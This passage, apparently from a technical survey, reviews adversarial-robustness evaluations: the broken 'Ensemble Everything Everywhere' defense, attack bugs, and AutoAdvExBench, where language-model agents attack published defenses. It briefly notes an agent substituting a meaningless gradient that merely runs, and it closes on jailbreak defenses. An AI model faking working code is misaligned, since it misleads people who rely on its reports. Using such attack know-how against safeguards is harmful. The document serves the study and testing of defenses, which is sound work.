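The averages of the original logits are 3, 4.67 and 0.67, so averaging picks class 2. The second-highest values in the last column of the table are 0 for class 1, −2 for class 2 and −2 for class 3, so CrossMax picks class 1. Raising the 9 to 900 would not change these final scores. To change the prediction, the attacker has to make another layer give class 2 its highest logit. For example, if layer 2's logits become 3, 4 and 1, the final scores are −1, 0 and −2, and CrossMax picks class 2.

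(The released code uses k = 3. With only three layers that would mean taking the lowest value in each column, and class 2 would win the original example, so k = 3 makes sense only with more layers.)

CrossMax stops one layer from overruling the others, but it also makes the gradient much less useful. Each final score depends on the k-th highest entry in its column, so the gradient at any step reflects only a few layers. In the example, class 1's score stays at exactly 0 as long as layers 1 and 2 both rank it first, however close the other classes get. PGD therefore has to use the other classes' scores, and a different layer may supply the k-th highest value after each step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker" and count it as a strength. It makes PGD's search harder, but that doesn't show that adversarial examples are rarer.

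### The claim and the evidence for it

The strongest version again used CrossMax, this time to combine three self-ensembles from separate training runs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized networks, at a perturbation bound of 8/255, and compared it with the best networks then on RobustBench.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Claimed accuracy | After both of AutoAttack's attacks | Leader at the time |
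|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 71.88% | 68.75% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 48.16% | 37.32% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes, light | 78.13% | 72.65% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes, light | 51.28% | 43.04% | 42.67% |

The paper's headline claims come from the third column. Fort's post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* describes the method as matching or exceeding state-of-the-art robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

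The fourth column makes the claim look much weaker. AutoAttack's randomized version runs two attacks in a row and counts the images that survive. The higher figures appear to come from showing the finished adversarial images to the network again with fresh noise. This can be justified because a noisy network sometimes gets an image wrong by chance, and AutoAttack counts that as an error. But fresh noise can also make a fragile adversarial example fail, as random resizing did, so the defense scores higher because the attack was weak. By AutoAttack's own count, the defense without adversarial training trailed the leaders on both datasets, and with adversarial training it led on CIFAR-100 by less than half a point.

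The samples were also small, at 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100. The 78.13% is 100 correct images out of 128, and six more errors would have lowered the defense's accuracy to the leader's.

Still, there were reasons to take the defense seriously. Its designers had evaluated it with the same test everyone else used. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as they added components, from about 40% with the blurred copies alone to about 50% with the self-ensemble and about 70% with three self-ensembles. They also checked for gradient masking by replacing the k-th-highest rule with a plain average on one CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy under attack dropped from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that it would have dropped much further if CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples.

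That argument is weak because both versions included the random noise, which could mask gradients in each. One would also expect a drop of almost 19 points if the k-th-highest rule were hindering the attack. Computing adversarial images on the averaging version and testing them on the CrossMax version could have settled the question, but the paper does not report such a test.

### Perturbations that people can recognize

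The most persuasive evidence was visual. Attacks on an ordinary network usually produce changes that look like static, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their network, the changes looked like the target class. An elephant turned green and spiky when the target was a dinosaur, and a pear gained an edge down the middle that made it look like two apples. Starting from plain gray, the attack produced recognizable pictures of many classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model whose adversarial attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust.

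The gradients that drew a dinosaur came from one component of the defense, so they don't show that the gradients of the whole defense are useful to an attacker. The attack used only the network that classifies the blurred copies, without the self-ensemble or CrossMax. On CIFAR-100, that network had the lowest accuracy under attack of any version in the paper, 25% by the headline measure. The attack also allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the bound in the robustness claim.

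Another experiment in the same paper further weakens the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary, undefended ImageNet classifiers, but built the perturbation as a sum of patches at many resolutions and added noise and random shifts during the search. This too produced pictures that people could recognize, although such classifiers have almost no robustness. The recognizable shapes can therefore come from the mixture of resolutions, the noise and the shifts. The defense applies the same three to images before its network processes them, which may be why attacks on it look meaningful.

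### A test with planted adversarial examples

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) began with two checks for gradient masking, including plotting the loss surface around test images, as Engstrom and colleagues had done for adversarial logit pairing. They concluded that both the defense's randomness and the way it combines its layers cause severe gradient masking.

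The other check measures the attack instead of the defense. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image x, the procedure is:

1. Make many slightly changed copies of x well inside the bound ε, and one or more copies at exactly the distance ε.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer and record the features, the numbers that the last layer receives.
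3. Train a new last layer with only two classes, "inside" and "edge", until it sorts every one of these copies correctly. If that is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from x. The network labels x as "inside", and at least one permitted change makes it answer "edge", so an adversarial example certainly exists.
5. Record how often the attack finds one, and compare this with random guessing that uses about as many tries.

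With ε = 8/255, for instance, the inner copies might stay within 4/255 and the planted ones might be at 8/255. Everything before the last layer stays the same, including whatever makes the defense hard to attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original layer's.

They require a success rate of at least 95%. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere found the planted adversarial examples only 60% of the time, so its failure to find others can't support a claim that none exist.

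Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Sarkar and colleagues had claimed 60.15% accuracy for one of the two, but the attack in their evaluation found only 4% of the planted examples. The attack code had left some of the network's internal statistics free to change. Once Zimmermann and colleagues froze these and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

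Sen and colleagues' evaluation of their voting ensemble, EMPIR, passed the planted test with a perfect score but was still wrong. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the code attacked the ensemble's predicted label instead of the true label. If EMPIR misclassified a cat as a dog, the attack pushed the prediction away from "dog" and sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't detect this error because its two-class network always labels the starting image correctly.

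Planting more examples makes the test easier, and training the last layer on more inner copies makes it harder, so a tester could tune the difficulty until a weak attack passes. This is why the comparison with random guessing matters. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four of the improved attacks that had broken other defenses also scored below 95%. Their scores suggest that even stronger attacks on those defenses exist.

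### The corrected attack

Having found masking, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the attack step by step. They used 100 test images, a bound of 8/255 and the version of the defense whose code was public. These are the corrected results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
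| The same, with gradients averaged over the random choices | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% |

Using many more PGD steps strengthened the attack a little. Removing CrossMax was the single change that helped most, by more than 21 points. The transfer attack did much better than the direct one, the same reversal that exposed stochastic activation pruning. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not try a transfer attack when they checked for gradient masking.

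The averaging in the fourth row is expectation over transformation, which handles the random noise and shifts. It lowered accuracy by only about five points. The final tuning lowered it by another 16, so a tester who stopped after handling CrossMax and the randomness would have reported more than twice the final accuracy.

The team also built an attack based on the self-adjusting APGD. Taking the better result of the two attacks lowered accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack had left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 48%.

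With 100 images, a score of 11% is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 19%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the original claim, but matters more for deciding whether any robustness remains, because an undefended network has almost none at this perturbation bound. Adversarially trained networks keep far more, 44% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

### How the first attack broke its own bound

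The first version of the attack report, posted on November 22, 2024, gave much lower figures.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| First report | 4% | 1% |
| Corrected report | 11% | 14% |

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes what went wrong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked how far each image had moved, and could not get the same results. He then examined the attackers' code, which was in a private repository.

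The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept every pixel value within 8 of its value at the start of that round. But each later round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel with an original value of 100 could reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third, and still pass every check because no single round had changed it by more than 8.

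When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. He shows one of the resulting images, with a visible change of 83/255.

Fort writes that the error could make changes up to 20 times too large, while the corrected attack report gives a figure of up to ten times. Both can be right. Twenty rounds of 8/255 would permit a total change of 160/255, which explains Fort's figure. His example is a little over ten times the bound, so the smaller figure may describe what the attack actually produced. A change of 160/255 is enough to turn any image gray, so an attack that succeeded at that size would not be evidence against any defense.

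Jie Zhang, the attack report's first author, quickly confirmed the bug in an email on December 10, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later and apologized. They reran the attack with the correct bound. The report, which had the words "Is Not Robust" in its first title, later appeared as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

Carlini and Tramèr made this mistake despite having spent years finding similar errors in other people's evaluations. People look less hard for bugs when they get the result they expected, whether they are attackers who see accuracy fall to 1% or designers of a defense who see it stay high. A successful attack is easy to verify in principle, but outsiders could not verify this one while the code was private.

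### Saving the images and checking them separately

The corrected report recommends a simple precaution, which is to divide the work between two programs:

1. The first program runs the attack and saves the adversarial images to disk.
2. The second program loads the original test images and the saved ones. It computes the largest change in each image and rejects any that exceed ε.
3. The same second program runs the complete defense on the remaining images and reports its accuracy.

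The faulty code checked the bound, but the check failed because the variable meant to hold the original image no longer held it. The second program reads the originals from the dataset and doesn't use the attack's rounds, step sizes or starting points, so a bug in the attack can't affect it. It would have found a change of almost 16/255 after two rounds of the attack.

Separate programs also keep a tester from accidentally reporting accuracy on the wrong version of the defense. An attack sometimes runs on a modified copy, like the one here without CrossMax, but the second program loads only the complete defense. Because this defense is randomized, the program should classify each saved image several times.

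With a bound of 8/255, the images can be saved as ordinary image files without exceeding the bound. On the 0 to 255 scale, the original pixel values and the bound are whole numbers, so rounding an allowed value to the nearest whole number keeps it within the bound. Rounding may undo a few of the weakest adversarial examples, which makes the check slightly conservative.

### Fort's reply and the versions nobody else has tested

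Fort's note from January 2025 remains the main published reply. In it he describes the bug and argues that the defense keeps "non-trivial" robustness when attackers respect the bound. He points out that Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues had attacked a weaker model from a quick demonstration notebook. He attacked a stronger version, which uses all 54 ResNet152 layers for which he had trained classifiers, and got a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

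This is a fair complaint about the target, but the result does little to support the original claim. The designers had reported 46% for a single self-ensemble on CIFAR-100 and 48% for three combined. If a designer's own adaptive attack leaves only a little over 20%, the published figures were roughly twice as high as they should have been. The note gives no sample size and few details of the attack, so outsiders can't judge whether more tuning would lower the figure further. More tuning by the other team lowered the CIFAR-10 figure a great deal.

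Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. In a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. The attacks had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other, and the audience mostly agreed with the new answers. If a permitted change turns a house into a road, the new answer is correct and the image no longer fits the definition of an adversarial example.

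CIFAR images are tiny and often ambiguous, so this surely happens sometimes, but two images chosen by the defense's designer can't show how often. A better experiment would take successful attacks at random, mix them with the unmodified originals, and ask people who don't know which is which to label them. To raise accuracy from 13.6% to 48%, people would have to agree with the network's label on about two thirds of the images that the attack turned from right to wrong. This assumes that the attacked network labels about 66% of clean images correctly, as the paper's self-ensembles do. Counting such images as correct would also raise the scores of adversarially trained networks, so the defense's rank might not improve.

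Outsiders have not yet tested several versions of the defense. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues could not attack the larger models or those with adversarial training, including the networks behind the 78% and 51% claims, because the designers had not released the weights. A public reproduction, *self ensembling resnet152*, comes with source code and usage examples, but a successful attack on it would not prove that the original is vulnerable.

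The adversarially trained versions could well be more robust than the ones already broken. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained them with single-step FGSM, for only a few passes through the data. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that training on single-step examples can mask gradients, and here that would add to the masking from CrossMax and the noise. The claimed 78% would also exceed the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench. Anyone who gets the weights could start with the attack that worked best on the smaller version, and would need to run it on far more than 128 images.

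## AI agents that attack published defenses

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defenses they attacked, so they thought a person would always have to fit the attack to the defense. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed package such as AutoAttack, but a program can also examine each defense and choose a strategy for it, and researchers built one in 2021. An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run code and correct its own work. By July 2025, such agents could break more than a third of a varied set of published defenses.

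### A search through known techniques

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that experts mostly build adaptive attacks from the same parts. They collected these parts into a library of attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for the combination that works best against a given defense.

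1. Run a standard APGD attack on altered copies of the network, trying BPDA wherever it could apply and then removing each layer that could be removed. Keep the copy that produces the strongest attack.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, and keep the best 16.
3. Double the number of images, test the remaining combinations again, and keep the best quarter. Repeat until one is left.
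4. Set aside the images that this attack fools, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the others until there are three attacks.

The tool computes each attack on the altered copy but counts it as successful only if it fools the original defense. Discarding weak combinations early saves computation. Testing 64 combinations on 100 images, 16 on 200 and 4 on 400 takes 11,200 single-image attacks, compared with 25,600 for testing all 64 on 400 images.

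Yao and colleagues ran the tool on 24 defenses. On ten of them it left accuracy at least 3 points lower than AutoAttack did, and on one of those it was 50.8 points lower. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong. These included five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, where the results differed by less than 0.1 points. For three defenses, an attack designed by people is available for comparison:

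| Defense | AutoAttack | Search tool | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Stutz and colleagues' detector | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

For the first row, Yao and colleagues removed from the library the kind of attack that had already beaten k-Winners-Take-All, and the tool found another that did nearly as well. In the last row, the tool beat the designers' own adaptive attack, but only with a sequence of eight attacks. With the usual three, it left the defense with 39.54% accuracy under attack.

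The search automates the choosing and tuning, which take up much of an expert's time. But people invented every part in the library, some for the attacks on the 2018 conference defenses. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit and thought that automation could not yet find truly new attacks.

### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

A language model can write code that no existing library includes. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) tested how much this helps by having GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write the code for an attack from his instructions.

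The target, AI-Guardian, had appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that year. It depends on a secret. Before classifying an image, the server stamps a fixed pattern on it, and the network f has learned to give stamped images a scrambled label. Suppose the scrambling turns 3 into 7. The network then answers 3 for a plain three and 7 for a stamped one, and the server changes the 7 back to a 3. In symbols, the defended classifier g is

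$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big), \qquad t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

where the mask M is 1 for pixels that stay and 0 for pixels that the pattern Z replaces, and P is the scrambling of the labels. The attacker has f and can query g but does not know M, P or Z. Carlini's attack recovers them one at a time:

1. **The mask.** Submit a black image, then copies with a single pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the output unchanged, the pattern covers that pixel. For an MNIST digit this takes 785 queries.
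2. **The scrambled labels.** Using only f, take ten PGD steps from each digit toward every other digit. A three moves most easily toward 7, because training taught the network to answer 7 for a three with a small alteration.
3. **The pattern.** Start from a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until f, with the guessed pattern, gives the same outputs as the real defense.

The attacker then has a complete copy of the defense. Carlini trained 100 networks to test each step, and each step worked on all 100. On the network that AI-Guardian's designers had released, the full attack produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time at ε = 0.25 on MNIST and reduced accuracy to 0%. The paper's introduction instead describes a drop from 98% to 8%, but the 8% is probably the share of images that did not get the chosen label. The designers acknowledged that the attack works.

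GPT-4 only did the programming. Carlini supplied every idea, including some that could not work. He asked for code to recover the pattern before he realized that he needed the scrambled labels first, and GPT-4 wrote code that ran correctly but achieved nothing. It never asked for clarification and kept repeating mistakes that he had corrected. He had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster by hand. He had chosen this defense partly because it was "obviously insecure". Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time with a bound of 2.0, which is twice the full range of a pixel value and would let an attacker replace the whole picture.

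### How much defense code still runs

Carlini and Tramèr, two of the four people who had written that adaptive attacks can't be automated, later helped build a test of whether a language model can carry out a whole attack. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an agent gets a defense's code and has to produce adversarial images. The benchmark needed many defenses whose code still ran, and these were hard to find.

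They began with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to arXiv, a public archive of research papers, over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team discarded papers without a link to code and reviewed the rest by hand. This left 211 papers that certainly proposed a defense, had public code and differed enough from one another. They kept only a few variants of adversarial training, because the same attack would probably work on all of them.

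They then spent a few hours trying to run each paper's code, and could reproduce only 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. The 46 papers supplied 51 implementations, because some papers propose more than one defense and some defenses have more than one version.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a paper's results aren't necessarily wrong because its code doesn't run, and someone with more time could presumably revive more of the code. But an outsider who wants to check an old claim will usually fail before running any attack. To keep a claim testable, designers would need to release the trained weights as well as the code, so that nobody has to repeat the training, and record the exact version of every library. The 22% also means that the benchmark covers the better-maintained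 part of the literature, which may not be typical in other ways.

For comparison, the team added 24 defenses from a self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin published at Google in 2020. These also come from the literature, but their code was rewritten for the course to be as short and readable as possible. The benchmark has 75 targets, 51 with researchers' own messy code and 24 with teaching code.

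### From code to adversarial images

The agent may receive the paper, the source code, a working example of how to run the defense, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images. It can change the images by any method, but it must return all 1,000 within the bound, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. Giving the agent the paper did not help, and sometimes hurt, because the agent usually got stuck in the code before it could use the paper's description of the defense.

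An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. For a defense that classifies 80% of clean images correctly, the attack must bring accuracy below 40%. The output is a set of images, so a separate program can check it. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had no such check.

Language models could not do this in one go. Given a defense's code and paper and asked for an attack, three models broke nothing, even with eight attempts each. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, the best of them broke three defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four steps in order:

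1. Rewrite the defense as a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has usable gradients.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend FGSM to a multi-step attack such as PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations the agent got through each step, depending on which language model controlled it. The last row gives the average accuracy that remained, compared with 85.8% when an attacker returns the images unchanged.

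| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD works | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average accuracy left | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 implementations, and on half of them it never got a working version of the defense. These were software engineering failures, so they are weak evidence of whether the model could have designed an attack. On nine more it had a working function but no gradient, usually because the defense contained a step without an obvious smooth substitute.

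Another nine had a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case the agent wrapped the difficult step in a block of code and declared its gradient to be the sum of the input pixels, which runs without an error but is unrelated to the defense. The last two failed at PGD because of obfuscated gradients, and the agent never found a way around them. Tramèr and colleagues had said that this part of the work needs a person, and agents were still bad at it in March 2025.

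The agents also struggled with old code. Sixteen of the 51 implementations use version 1 of TensorFlow, a software library that has since changed a great deal, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Excluding those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 35, or 31%.

### Scores in March and July 2025

The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives scores for single agents. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported newer scores in the version published at ICML that July.

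| Date | Agent | Teaching code broken | Real code broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| March 2025 | At least one of the agents | 83% | 27% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| July 2025 | Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The 13% is uncertain. The March paper counts 6 of 51 in one place, which is 12%, and 9 of 51 in another, which is 17%.)

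The benchmark's main finding is the gap between the two columns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on teaching code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test on teaching code alone would have missed this improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke five fewer of the 24 teaching defenses than its predecessor and five more of the 51 real ones, but with sets this small, some of that could be chance.

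Models that reason at length before answering generally did worse in March, at least within this agent's framework. The success rate also fell when o3-mini reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work after every five actions and offered advice.

A perfect agent would not score 100% on the benchmark. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 87% on clean images to 44.04%, which is slightly more than half, so an agent that matched AutoAttack on that network would fail. Most of the several adversarially trained networks in the benchmark are more robust than Mądry's. The scores therefore understate how often the agents ran a competent attack, though it is hard to know by how much.

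### Agents compared with earlier human attacks

The 51 defenses include several that people had already broken. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any agent achieved in March 2025.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Best agent | Best human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Sabre, first version | 99.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Under 5% |
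| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11% |
| EMPIR | 73.9% | Not broken | 1.5% |

The human attackers and the agents did not always attack the same networks, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. The agents nearly matched the humans on the first two defenses and made almost no progress on the last two. They did not break any of the three ensembles in the table, even though human attackers had found little or no robustness in them. Old code may partly explain this for the ensembles from 2019 and 2020, but Ensemble Everything Everywhere dates from 2024, and its gradient masking is the more likely obstacle.

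An agent's failure to break a defense is therefore very weak evidence that the defense is robust. Testing Ensemble Everything Everywhere with one of these agents would have overstated its robustness even more than testing it with AutoAttack did.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not definitively break a defense, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings when they got it to run. For example, one agent reduced the accuracy of a Mixup Inference implementation to 1.9% under attack, while Tramèr and colleagues had reached only 43.9%. But the benchmark's implementation had 93.4% accuracy on clean images, which suggests that it used an ordinary network, whereas Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained one. The benchmark also applies the same bounds to every defense on a given dataset, even though the original claims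 may have used different ones. Defensive distillation's original claim was about the number of changed pixels, so an attack under an L-infinity bound doesn't test it directly.

The agents' language models may also have learned from published attacks on many of these defenses during training. Carlini and colleagues think this mattered little, because the scores were low and because giving the model the published attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. The second reason is fairly convincing for the March results, when the agents mostly failed at getting code to run. Both reasons are weaker for the July results, because a more capable model could make better use of an attack it had read about. This might have happened with Sabre, since Carlini had posted his attack on it in May 2024. The best test would use defenses published after the model's training data ends, and new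 ones appear often enough to make that possible.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Taken literally, the 2020 claim was wrong. By 2025 agents were carrying out the entire attack on some defenses, including k-Winners-Take-All, which Tramèr and colleagues had attacked themselves. Their reason for the claim, that each defense needs its own attack, has held up better. The agents succeeded when they could fit an attack to the defense's code, and mostly failed where the human attackers had needed a new idea about why the gradients were misleading.

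This work also suits automation because an agent's mistakes do little harm, as long as someone checks its images and nobody treats its failures as proof that a defense is robust. In March 2025, running the agent cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, and it took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor to work through all 75. Researchers have less reason to do this work themselves because they rarely get credit for breaking a single defense. A conference could run an agent on every submission with public code and ask designers to explain any successful attack before publication.

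The scores above probably understate what current agents can do. Much of the earlier models' difficulty was with programming, and language models have become much better at it since July 2025. No newer scores appear to have been published. In March 2026, the newest model in the benchmark's public log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

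Related work suggests that agents can now also search for attack ideas. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes an agent that looks for ways to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The agent proposes a method, measures how well it works and uses the result to propose a better one, for up to 100 rounds. The paper suggests applying the same loop to adversarial examples but does not test it there.

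AutoAdvExBench covers only image classifiers but mentions a possible extension to defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that the claims for twelve language model defenses were also overstated.
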